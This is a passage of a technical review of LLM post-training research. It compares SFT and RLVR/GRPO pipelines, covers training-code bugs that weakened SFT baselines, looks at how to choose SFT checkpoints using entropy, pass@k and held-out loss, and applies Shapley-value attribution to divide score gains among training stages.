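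However, a model that knows the components may still not benefit from RLVR. The Qwen model in Qu's string-editing experiments could perform each of the two operations separately, but GRPO did not help it until the SFT data included some examples that combined them. Cheng and colleagues' component-trained models, by contrast, already solved some composite questions, so GRPO had correct answers to reward.

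Qu also trained models on one operation alone and showed them the other only inside combined examples. After 300 of these examples, a Qwen2.5-1.5B model scored 1% on the second operation in isolation, yet GRPO raised its score on combined problems from 0.5% to 39.9%. A model can therefore learn to use a skill within a longer solution without passing a separate test of it. In these experiments, producing occasional complete solutions was a better predictor of whether GRPO could start learning than mastering the separate operations.

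### Can RLVR work without SFT?

Some pretrained models already solve enough problems for RLVR to work without SFT. Two studies provide all four scores needed to compare RLVR with and without SFT. Yeo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four benchmarks, and *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about videos on three. The averages are:

| Starting model | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Gain |
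|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no added SFT | 21.2 | 41.0 | +19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT on long traces | 47.3 | 49.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no added SFT | 62.6 | 64.6 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SFT on reasoning traces | 59.3 | 59.8 | +0.5 |

The interaction for the maths model is −17.4 points, meaning that RLVR added 17.4 points less after SFT than without it. SFT still raised the final score by 8.7 points. The size of the interaction is unreliable because the two RLVR stages used different prompts, rewards and length limits. The base model also scored only 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, well below chance, so part of RLVR's large gain without SFT probably came from learning to give usable answers.

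SFT lowered the video model's average score by 3.3 points when measured before RLVR and by 4.7 points when measured after it, so RLVR did not make up for the loss. The best of the four models was trained without SFT.

These results show that RLVR doesn't always need SFT on reasoning traces, but a model can still need SFT for a particular task, as some of Qu's models did. Misra and colleagues' model is an intermediate case, since GRPO worked without SFT but reached a much lower score.

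### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

Faulty training code can distort a comparison even when the SFT data are good. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two such faults were behind a series of claims that newer, mixed-policy methods beat the usual pipeline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage, for example by adding an expert's solutions to the groups of answers that GRPO compares.

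Both bugs arise when a batch is too large to process at once. The software divides it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save GPU memory by moving the optimiser to the CPU. In that configuration, a bug introduced in September 2024 copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the CPU. If a batch of 64 examples is split into eight micro-batches of eight, the update uses only the first eight examples.

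The second bug gave tokens the wrong weights. SFT should average the loss over all response tokens in the batch. OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed, instead averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. If one micro-batch has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as a token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each combination of fixes, using three seeds. The average covers five maths benchmarks and MMLU-Pro:

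| SFT code | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3 | – |
| Token weighting fixed | 49.1 | +0.8 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 | +5.1 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | +5.7 |

The effects of the two fixes are almost additive, with an interaction of −0.2. An SFT model trained with verl, an independent framework, scored 53.8, which is good evidence that the corrected code works as intended.

The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug affected only the SFT models they were compared with. If a method scores M and a bug lowers the baseline from B to B − b, the method's apparent advantage is

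M − (B − b) = (M − B) + b.

The comparison therefore adds every point the baseline lost to the new method's apparent gain. For example, the published scores of LUFFY, which adds expert solutions to GRPO's groups, average 52.7 on the six benchmarks. That is 4.4 points above SFT with both bugs but 1.3 points below corrected SFT.

Poor training settings can weaken a baseline even without a bug. The SFT baseline for SRFT, which applies SFT and reinforcement learning losses to the same batch, had a tenth of the learning rate used in the other papers. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline at 48.3, and better settings raised it to 53.8, which cut SRFT's advantage over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

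Limozin and colleagues then added 500 steps of GRPO to the SFT model trained in verl. This comparison uses six maths benchmarks, with one called Minerva in place of MMLU-Pro, so the SFT score is slightly different:

| Method | Average on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 |
| SRFT | 53.2 |
| HPT (switches between SFT and GRPO) | 52.7 |
| SFT | 52.2 |
| Prefix-RFT (continues partial expert solutions) | 51.8 |
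| LUFFY | 50.1 |
| ReLIFT (alternates SFT and reinforcement learning) | 48.8 |

Limozin and colleagues ran ReLIFT themselves and used published scores for the other mixed methods. SFT followed by GRPO beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points. A shorter version with 50 GRPO steps and a higher learning rate scored 55.6, using about half as much compute as LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, the full pipeline scored 52.4 after SFT and 59.9 after GRPO, which was below SRFT's 62.5.

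These results overturn the published claim that the mixed methods beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning on maths. Mixed training might still help if it started from a good SFT checkpoint, which none of the papers tried. Limozin and colleagues also could not confirm the exact SFT settings behind ReLIFT and HPT.

The bugs also affect how much RLVR appears to add. GRPO finished higher from the corrected SFT checkpoint than from the faulty one, so training from the faulty checkpoint did not repair all the damage. If it repaired some, subtracting the score before GRPO from the score after it would count points toward GRPO that correct SFT would already have provided.

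Other studies of SFT data may have the same problem. Yeo and colleagues trained with OpenRLHF, and Luo and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory, both of which had the same token-weighting bug. Both studies' SFT models were therefore probably somewhat weaker than they should have been. Yeo and colleagues put one response in each micro-batch, so the bug would have reduced the influence of tokens in their longest traces. The more serious optimiser bug would have affected either study only if the researchers moved the optimiser to the CPU.

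### The same SFT data on different pretrained models

Limozin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 46,000 maths problems and solutions. GRPO then added more than twice as many points as it had on Qwen:

| Pretrained model | After SFT | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks | 52.2 | 57.0 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five benchmarks | 33.9 | 43.7 | +9.8 |

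The Llama average leaves out AIME 2025, but this explains little of the gap. Qwen gained 5.4 points, from 57.1 to 62.5, on the five benchmarks used for both models. Llama's gain is also nearly twice Qwen's when measured in log-odds of the average score (0.41 compared with 0.22).

Pretraining probably accounts for much of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on far more mathematics than Llama, and after SFT it already earned over 80% of the possible reward on the GRPO training problems. Llama earned about 60%, which left more problems for it to learn from. The two models also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

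SFT seems to have mattered more for Llama. The mixed methods, which had no separate SFT stage, started with almost no reward on Llama, and the best of them reached only 21.5. But they also trained on expert solutions, and Limozin and colleagues did not run GRPO alone on either base model. The 9.8-point gain is therefore what GRPO added to a Llama model already trained on those solutions. The results don't show how much GRPO would have added without them.

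## Does the checkpoint with the best score make the best starting point?

A developer with several SFT checkpoints can seldom run RLVR from all of them, and usually picks the one with the highest score. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, companies often give SFT and reinforcement learning to separate teams that each optimise their own scores, so the SFT team tends to hand over its best-scoring model by default. The evidence for this choice is mixed. Misra and colleagues found that scores before GRPO barely predicted scores after it, but Limozin and colleagues' corrected SFT checkpoint beat the faulty one both before and after GRPO.

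The rule can work even if RLVR adds less to better checkpoints. If checkpoints a and b have scores S before RLVR and gain G from it, their final scores differ by

(S_a − S_b) + (G_a − G_b).

A checkpoint that starts 6 points ahead of another and gains 5 points less in the next stage still finishes 1 point ahead. Choosing the checkpoint with the better score fails only when its gain is smaller than the other's by more than its initial lead.

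### More SFT data, and a lead that lasted

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* supports the rule. Nvidia researchers built seven SFT datasets of increasing size, from 36,000 to 2.2 million solutions to maths and programming problems, written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each until its accuracy levelled off, then trained two of the resulting models further with reinforcement learning on maths problems. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the seventh dataset led the model trained on the fifth by 6.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 1.6 points after it.

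The final lead is small compared with the noise. With 64 answers per question, the team puts the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The results are therefore clearer evidence that the gap between these two models shrank than that any lead remained.

A second comparison is more convincing. The team's previous model, AceReason-Nemotron 1.0, started from a weaker SFT model that DeepSeek had released, and the team says that both models went through the same reinforcement learning recipe. The published scores give the newer model's lead on eight benchmarks:

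| Benchmark | Lead before reinforcement learning | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| BRUMO 2025 (competition maths) | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| MATH500 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| EvalPlus (short programs) | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The model with the better start finished ahead on all eight benchmarks. Its lead shrank on six, although barely on MATH500, and grew on two. The comparison may favour the newer model slightly, because the team used that model's SFT checkpoint to choose the sampling temperature.

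### The sampling temperature

The team's conclusion that stronger SFT models stay ahead holds only if the reinforcement learning uses a suitable temperature. Temperature controls how varied the model's answers are. The model divides the logits z by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so token i has a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the likelier one rises to 97.5% at T = 0.6 and falls to about 81% at T = 1.5.

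The team trained one SFT checkpoint at three temperatures. By the end of the second training stage, its scores had improved by different amounts:

| Training temperature | Entropy at the start | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 0.85 | about 0.26 | +5.6 | +8.4 |
| 1.0 | about 0.4 | +3.3 | +8.3 |

From the same starting checkpoint, the best temperature produced more than twice the gain on AIME 2024 that the worst did. At 0.6, the answers were too similar for the model to find many new solutions. At 1.0, they were so varied that the model earned lower rewards early on, and its entropy then fell. The team's rule of thumb is to choose a temperature that keeps the entropy of the sampled distribution near 0.3.

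Longer SFT often makes a model's choices more concentrated, so a heavily trained checkpoint may need a higher sampling temperature than a lightly trained one. If an experimenter compares the two at the same temperature, some of the difference in their gains may come from how well that temperature suits each checkpoint.

### Higher scores before RLVR, lower scores after

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tested the rule on many more checkpoints. Its Meta-led team trained Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B models on long reasoning traces, then applied GRPO at a fixed temperature of 1.0 with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. For Mistral and Qwen, they used the SFT data released with *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They ran GRPO at least four times for each SFT recipe, kept the recipe's best result, and averaged pass@1 over seven maths benchmarks.

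In one set of Llama models, a linear fit on scores before GRPO explained 43% of the variation in scores after it (R² = 0.43, a correlation of about 0.66). Models that scored higher before GRPO usually scored higher afterward. But the fit's errors still had about 75% of the spread of the scores after GRPO (√0.57), so the score before GRPO is a poor guide to choosing between close candidates.

Some choices of SFT data produced clear reversals in ranking. A Llama model trained with SFT on varied examples without repetition scored about 5% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on repeated examples, but about 6% higher after GRPO. Llama learned quickly from short examples, probably because they resembled its own answers, but models trained only on the shortest examples finished below those trained on a random selection.

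The evidence on extra passes through the same data is less clear than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, eight epochs of SFT gave a better score than two before GRPO but a visibly worse one after it. The caption of the figure it cites says that Mistral's SFT score improved for up to four epochs while its final score levelled off after two. The difference matters because a decline would mean that the extra epochs did harm, rather than just wasting compute. A little repetition usually helped, since two epochs on half of the examples tended to beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO.

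SFT substantially raised Qwen's score before GRPO, but the final scores were mostly similar whatever the SFT data, and several were lower than the score of a model trained without SFT. The Meta team therefore left Qwen out of its tests of how well a checkpoint's final score can be predicted.

### Better predictors than the score

Those tests covered two other measurements that a developer can make before starting GRPO. One is the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of solutions that the model has not trained on. This loss can rise while pass@1 is still improving. If training shifts probability toward one wording, so that an equally good alternative falls from 20% to 1%, the loss on that token rises from 1.6 to 4.6, but the model may still reach the right answer. With repeated epochs, the held-out loss eventually climbed steeply, and models with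 a higher loss gained less from GRPO.

The other is pass@k with a large k. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate for a problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k of the answers, drawn without replacement, are all wrong. If 4 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1.6% but pass@64 is about 69%. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so pass@64 indicates how many problems it has a chance of improving.

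Spearman's rank correlation measures how well each predictor ordered the checkpoints. It is 1 if the predicted and actual rankings match, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| What varied in SFT | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, epochs and number of examples | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, epochs and number of examples | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
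| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss column is blank where the models trained on different kinds of examples, because each dataset had its own validation examples and the losses were not comparable.

Both alternatives ranked the checkpoints better than pass@1 did, but the samples were small (16 Llama models and 10 Mistral models in the first two rows). Final scores were harder to predict than rankings. When the team fitted a line to half of the Mistral models and predicted the other half, pass@64 had an average R² of 0.57, with an uncertainty of 0.32. Pass@64 requires sampling many answers per problem, but this takes little compute compared with an RLVR run, which took up to five days on eight GPUs.

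### The same SFT run, stopped at different times

Aphale and Liu varied only the length of SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, then gave each one the same 400 steps of GRPO at a temperature of 1.0. All the checkpoints also trained on the same GRPO prompts, which avoids the complication in Olmo 3 of filtering the prompts separately for each model. The averages over three seeds, on 40 test problems, were:

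| SFT epochs | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@10 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10 after GRPO, fuller evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The ranking almost completely reversed when judged by peak scores during training. The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 had the lowest peak, 32.5 points below that of the checkpoint with the lowest pass@1. The reversal also appeared in pass@1, not just pass@10. In the run Aphale and Liu describe in detail, pass@1 stayed between 27.6% and 33.5% after 1.0 epochs of SFT, but fell to 2.0% by step 200 after 5.8 epochs.

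The differences are much smaller in the fuller evaluation, which used 128 answers per problem instead of 20. The same two checkpoints finished only 4.4 points apart, and the best result came after 1.9 epochs. GRPO also lowered pass@10 at every SFT length in this evaluation, whereas the peaks suggest large improvements for the checkpoints with the least SFT.

The number of answers can't explain the disagreement, because the pass@k estimate has the same expected value with 20 answers as with 128. Choosing the peak of several noisy measurements can't explain it either. That should make the training scores too high, yet the 5.8-epoch model scored 55.3% in the fuller evaluation, above its peak of 48.1%. Some other difference between the two evaluations must be responsible, and Aphale and Liu don't identify it. In both evaluations, the checkpoint with the best pass@1 was the worst place to start.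 By the fuller evaluation, choosing it over the 1.9-epoch checkpoint would lower the score by 9 points.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such reversal. Its pass@1 rose from 35.1% after 1.0 epochs of SFT to 41.3% after 5.8. GRPO then slightly improved pass@10 at all four SFT lengths tested, to between 84.1% and 88.4%, with the 1.0-epoch checkpoint scoring lowest. Aphale and Liu continued SFT to 9.6 epochs, and entropy never fell as low as it had in the Qwen model, but they did not run GRPO from those later checkpoints.

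### Does low entropy explain the reversal?

Aphale and Liu attribute Qwen's reversal to a loss of entropy. Longer SFT lowered the model's entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. In their account, GRPO then pushed the success rate down until most groups had identical rewards and gave no training signal.

Entropy before GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the peak score, compared with −0.75 for pass@1. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because entropy, pass@1 and the peak score all changed as SFT went on. Anything else that changed with SFT length, such as the model's plasticity, could produce similar correlations.

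Entropy is also a poor way to judge individual checkpoints. Aphale and Liu propose treating a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18. In the seed they used to set this threshold, the rule flags the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had the best average in the fuller evaluation, and passes the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which had the second worst.

Raising entropy directly did not help either. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability away from the example's token and spreads it over the whole vocabulary. Their 5.8-epoch checkpoint with label smoothing had the study's highest pass@1 before GRPO (60.0%) and its lowest peak pass@10 during GRPO (21.4%). They argue that the added entropy was useless because it fell on irrelevant tokens instead of plausible alternatives. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why pass@1 more than tripled. This is the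 most extreme failure of the highest-score rule in any of these studies, though it comes from one seed.

Acikgoz and colleagues' comparison of SFT with on-policy distillation is stronger evidence against entropy as a complete explanation. Every distilled model finished RLVR ahead of every SFT model, although the two groups started with similar accuracy and overlapping entropy. Some SFT models even started with more entropy than some of the distilled models.

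The entropy during training also doesn't fit Aphale and Liu's account, in which a model stalls because it has lost its variety. The SFT models stopped improving by about step 100 even though their entropy was largely intact, while the distilled models' entropy fell as their accuracy rose.

One possible reason is that entropy does not distinguish useful from useless variety. A model that splits its probability evenly between two synonyms has the same entropy at that token, about 0.69 nats, as one that splits it evenly between a correct method and a wrong one. Only the choice of method changes the reward and so gives GRPO a signal to learn from. High entropy therefore does not guarantee a gain from RLVR, even though low entropy can limit it.

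A low learning rate may also have handicapped the SFT models. Acikgoz and colleagues trained them at 10⁻⁶, the same rate they used for distillation and a tenth of the rate in their SFT warm-up experiments. A higher rate might have produced SFT checkpoints that gained more from RLVR.

Among the distilled checkpoints, the one with the highest accuracy before RLVR was also the best starting point. It had 50 steps of distillation and reached 43.1% after RLVR. Later checkpoints had already begun to lose accuracy before RLVR, and they finished between 38.5% and 40.8%. Too much distillation lowered the score immediately, whereas too much SFT can make a checkpoint a worse starting point while its score is still rising.

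### The best start for which stage?

A checkpoint may also be a good start for one kind of training and a bad one for another. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared a 4B student in several ways and then distilled the same 14B teacher into each version:

| Preparation before distillation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| SFT, 25 steps | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| SFT, 75 steps | 31.3% | 34.7% |
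| SFT, 150 steps | 33.4% | 35.3% |
| SFT, 250 steps | 33.8% | 35.1% |
| SFT, 348 steps | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| RLVR | 38.5% | 28.4% |

The student prepared with RLVR started with the highest score and finished with the lowest. It was already within 3.6 points of the teacher's accuracy, so it had little to gain from imitating the teacher. It also solved problems less like the teacher did, with an initial KL divergence from the teacher of about 0.40, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the students prepared with SFT. Distillation then overwrote much of what it had learned from RLVR, as described earlier.

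For the SFT-prepared students, the starting score was a reasonable guide to the final score. The longest SFT run started highest and finished within a point of the best, while the shortest started lowest and finished last.

A developer with these checkpoints would do best to keep the RLVR-trained student and skip distillation, because its 38.5% is higher than any score in the last column. A ranking of starting points leaves out the option of skipping the stage, and even the best starting point can lead to a worse model than the developer already has.

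### Splitting the final score into performance and plasticity

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, propose a way to describe the trade-off between a good score now and a large gain later. They write the final score as

A_post = P_sft + PL_rl,

where P_sft is the score after SFT, A_post is the score that unlimited reinforcement learning would eventually reach, and PL_rl is the model's "RL plasticity".

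No run has unlimited compute, so they estimate A_post by fitting a curve to the scores during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(x) = P_sft + (A_post − P_sft) / (1 + (x/C)^−B),

where x is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, since the denominator is then 2, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

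The formula for A_post is true by definition, so it doesn't explain where the final score comes from, and no experiment could contradict it. Ding and colleagues define plasticity as PL_rl = A_post − P_sft, and substituting this into the formula gives A_post = A_post. This is still checkpoint subtraction, but with an estimated ceiling in place of a measured final score.

The two terms are also not independent, because plasticity is the ceiling minus the SFT score. If two checkpoints have the same ceiling and one scores 5 points higher after SFT, its plasticity is 5 points lower, even if both are equally capable of learning. Across many checkpoints, this subtraction creates a negative correlation between SFT score and plasticity. If SFT scores and ceilings are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

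Ding and colleagues found that plasticity mostly declined as SFT continued, and suggest that imitation uses up the model's capacity to explore. This arithmetic explains part of the decline, and the figures can't show how much of the rest reflects a real loss of adaptability. In Schulz's experiments, by contrast, plasticity meant how well models learned a new task, which researchers can measure separately from the starting score.

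The ceilings themselves are more useful than the decomposition. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on five SFT datasets, saved checkpoints along the way, and estimated the ceiling of each. This table compares the checkpoint with the highest SFT score to the one with the highest ceiling:

| SFT examples | Highest SFT score | Its ceiling | Highest ceiling from the same data | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
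| 1,000 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 0.6 |
| 102,000, easy | 74.8 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 2.0 |
| 102,000, mixed | 75.7 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 2.2 |
| 102,000, hard | 76.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 2.5 |
| 889,000 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 0.9 |

The best-scoring checkpoint never had the highest ceiling, but the shortfall was at most 2.5 points. Some of this shortfall is noise. The fitted curves missed later scores in the same runs by about 0.9 points on average, and the ceilings are presumably less certain because they are estimates for unlimited compute. Picking the highest of several noisy ceilings also exaggerates the shortfall.

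The score was more useful for choosing a dataset. Datasets with higher best scores also had higher best ceilings, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring model in the table would get one trained on 889,000 examples, with a ceiling within a point of the best.

Ding and colleagues recommend starting reinforcement learning when the held-out loss is within 2% of its minimum. With the largest dataset, an early checkpoint that had not reached this range had a ceiling of 80.7, compared with 84.0 for one inside it. Datasets with a lower minimum held-out loss also tended to have a higher ceiling (correlation −0.92). Ding and colleagues tested every model on the same 199 held-out problems and solutions, so they could compare losses between datasets, which the Meta team could not do.

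### Why the studies disagree

The studies that support the highest-score rule mostly compared different amounts of data, while the clearest reversals came from repeating a small dataset. The number of epochs alone does not explain the difference, because the Nvidia team trained for five or six epochs and Aphale and Liu for up to 5.8. But the Nvidia team had as many as 2.2 million examples, and Aphale and Liu had only 5,000 problems. Ding and colleagues found no clear fall in the ceiling after about eight epochs on 889,000 examples, but a sharp fall after about 30 epochs on 102,000 easy examples. A model that sees a few examples many times can memorise their wording, and its score may not reveal this. Repetition is the most likely explanation but not the only possible one, because the experiments also differed in learning rate and in how much of the network was trained.

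The pretrained model matters too. Aphale and Liu used the same recipe on both models, and only Qwen, which solved far fewer problems before GRPO, showed a reversal. When a model's success rate is already low, a smaller drop is enough to leave most of its groups with no correct answers. But the models also differed in size and pretraining, and two models are too few to show which difference caused the reversal.

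The length of reinforcement learning can also change how checkpoints rank. One of Ding and colleagues' checkpoints from the largest dataset has an SFT score of 69.2 and a fitted ceiling of 82.5, and a later one has a score of 73.0 and a fitted ceiling of 80.1. According to the fitted curves, the later checkpoint stays ahead until the earlier one overtakes it at about 67 exaFLOPs of reinforcement learning per run (an exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The difference near the crossing is smaller than the error of the fit, so this is only an illustration of how a longer run can favour a checkpoint with a lower score but a higher ceiling.

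The limit on answer length may have had a similar effect. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the first stage of reinforcement learning limited answers to 8,000 tokens. Scores fell, then recovered to roughly where they had started. The large gains came in later stages, with limits of 16,000 and 24,000. The Meta team used the same SFT data but kept the limit at 8,000 throughout, so its models may have gained less than they could have, especially those that had learned to write long answers.

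Temperature is the most important difference that nobody has tested directly. Both studies that found reversals trained every checkpoint at a temperature of 1.0. If a higher temperature let the heavily trained checkpoints explore more, the reversals could shrink or disappear. Aphale and Liu tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it lowered the peak scores of both the 1.0-epoch and the 5.8-epoch checkpoints.

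Repeating their Qwen experiment with the temperature tuned separately for each SFT length would settle much of this question. If the 5.8-epoch checkpoint still finished last, longer SFT would have damaged the model in a way that tuning the temperature can't repair. Until someone runs that test, a developer can use the score to choose between SFT datasets of similar style and rely on held-out loss and pass@64 to decide when to stop SFT.

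## How can credit be divided among stages that interact?

Measuring how much each stage contributed requires a number for every stage, whereas a developer choosing between checkpoints only has to rank them. An attribution rule calculates these numbers by dividing a pipeline's total change among its stages. When stages interact, there is more than one reasonable attribution rule.

### Five ways to divide 14.6 points

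The distillation experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues provides the four scores needed to compare the rules. The 4B student reached 29.2% with distillation alone, 35.3% with an added SFT warm-up, 42.2% with added teacher adaptation (improving the teacher with RLVR), and 43.8% with both. Together, the two changes added 14.6 points, which is the credit to divide.

The interaction is −4.5 points. It lowers the warm-up's gain from 6.1 to 1.6 and teacher adaptation's gain from 13.0 to 8.5, and the rules differ only in where they put it:

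| Attribution rule | Warm-up | Teacher adaptation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change added alone | 6.1 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Sequential, warm-up first | 6.1 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Sequential, teacher adaptation first | 1.6 | 13.0 | 14.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.6 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Shapley value | 3.85 | 10.75 | 14.6 |

Leave-one-out is the removal measurement described earlier, and sequential attribution is the same as checkpoint subtraction. As in the invented example with stages A and B, only the sequential rules and the Shapley value give the right total. The Shapley value averages the two sequential rows, so it assigns half of the −4.5 to each change.

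Teacher adaptation gets more credit than the warm-up under every rule, but how much more is much less certain, since it ranges from 1.4 to 8 times the warm-up's credit depending on the rule.

Switching to log-odds makes little difference here. The interaction is still negative, at −0.21, and the warm-up's Shapley share is 27% of the total, compared with 26% when measured in points.

The choice of rule hardly matters when the interaction is small. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) divides a fund's return between the choice of countries and the choice of stocks. The interaction in its example is only 0.1 percentage points, and all the rules agree to within that amount.

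A positive interaction makes leave-one-out credits sum to more than the total gain, the reverse of what a negative interaction does. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 7B Qwen model to formalise descriptions of optimisation problems. Accuracy was 9.1% before training, 34.1% after SFT alone, 23.5% after GRPO alone and 58.3% after SFT followed by GRPO, so the interaction is +9.8 points. Leave-one-out credits SFT with 34.8 points and GRPO with 24.2, a total of 59.0, but the model gained only 49.2.

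The paper calls SFT "by far the dominant driver" of the improvement, but that depends on the rule used to divide credit. Subtracting checkpoints in training order splits the credit almost evenly, with 25.0 points for SFT and 24.2 for GRPO, while the Shapley value gives them 29.9 and 19.3. The sign of the interaction also depends on the scale, since it is +9.8 in points but −0.13 in log-odds. The scores are consistent with a test of 132 problems, in which case 9.8 points is only 13 problems.

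### What else differed between the four runs?

Acikgoz and colleagues' four runs differ in more than whether each of the two changes was present. The 35.3% matches their result for a 150-step warm-up on the original teacher's solutions, while the combined run used 75 steps on the adapted teacher's solutions. A 75-step warm-up on the original teacher's solutions scored 34.65%. With that score, the interaction becomes about −3.9 and the warm-up's Shapley share becomes 3.5. The source of the solutions still differs, and if the adapted teacher's solutions made the warm-up more effective, the interaction for an identical warm-up would be more negative than −3.9.

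The response length limit during distillation may also have differed between runs. Acikgoz and colleagues list 4,096 tokens for their basic distillation runs and 8,192 for runs with a warm-up or an adapted teacher. If the shorter limit lowered the 29.2% baseline by b points, then each change's stand-alone gain is b points too high, its Shapley share is b/2 points too high, and the interaction is b points too negative. The leave-one-out figures would not change, because they don't use the baseline.

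The credit also depends on when distillation stops. Without either change, the student's accuracy peaked at about 33.6% and then fell to 29.2%. With the warm-up, it peaked at 35.4% and stayed there. The warm-up therefore raised the peak by only 1.8 points, and most of its 6.1-point gain came from preventing the decline. Students of the most heavily adapted teachers also held their accuracy better than students of lightly adapted ones, which may be why the two changes overlap. Stopping distillation earlier could perhaps provide much of the same benefit.

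### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his rule in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group among its members. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, use it for bank forecasts, and the same formula works for training stages. Let v(S) be the score of a pipeline containing only the stages in the set S, minus the score with no stages. With n stages, stage i receives

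φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out stage i. The second bracket is the stage's conditional gain when the stages in S are present. The first is a weight, equal to the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly those stages come before stage i.

With two stages, both weights are 1/2, so the Shapley value equals the main effect calculated earlier for DPO in Olmo 3. With three stages, a stage's gain on its own has a weight of 1/3, its gain when only one other stage is present has a weight of 1/6 for each of the two possible stages, and its gain when both are present has a weight of 1/3.

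"Order" here means the order in which an experimenter adds stages to the recipe, which can differ from the order in which the stages run during training. DPO can run before RLVR in every recipe that contains both, and the calculation still includes the gain from adding DPO to a recipe that already had RLVR. That gain is the difference in performance between SFT–DPO–RLVR and SFT–RLVR.

*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) names four properties that together single out the Shapley value:

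- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total change.
- Symmetry: two stages that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- Dummy player: a stage that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: the shares for a sum of scores are the sums of the shares for each score. A stage's share of a benchmark average is therefore the average of its shares on the individual benchmarks.

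The other rules each lack at least one of these properties. Moehle and colleagues show this with two features that are exact substitutes, so either one alone raises performance from 0 to 1 and adding the second changes nothing. Leave-one-out gives both features 0. Adding each feature on its own gives each a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Sequential attribution gives 1 to whichever comes first. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, and it is the only one of these methods that treats them equally and assigns a total of 1.

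Shapley shares do not describe a stage's effect in any particular pipeline. The warm-up's share in Acikgoz and colleagues' experiment was 3.85 points, but no run gained that amount from it. For two stages with interaction I, a stage with Shapley share φ adds φ − I/2 without the other stage and φ + I/2 with it. A share of 3.85 could therefore mean a gain of 6.1 points alone and 1.6 in the full pipeline, as it did here, or the reverse. If I were −10, a stage with the same share would lower the finished model's score by 1.15 points.

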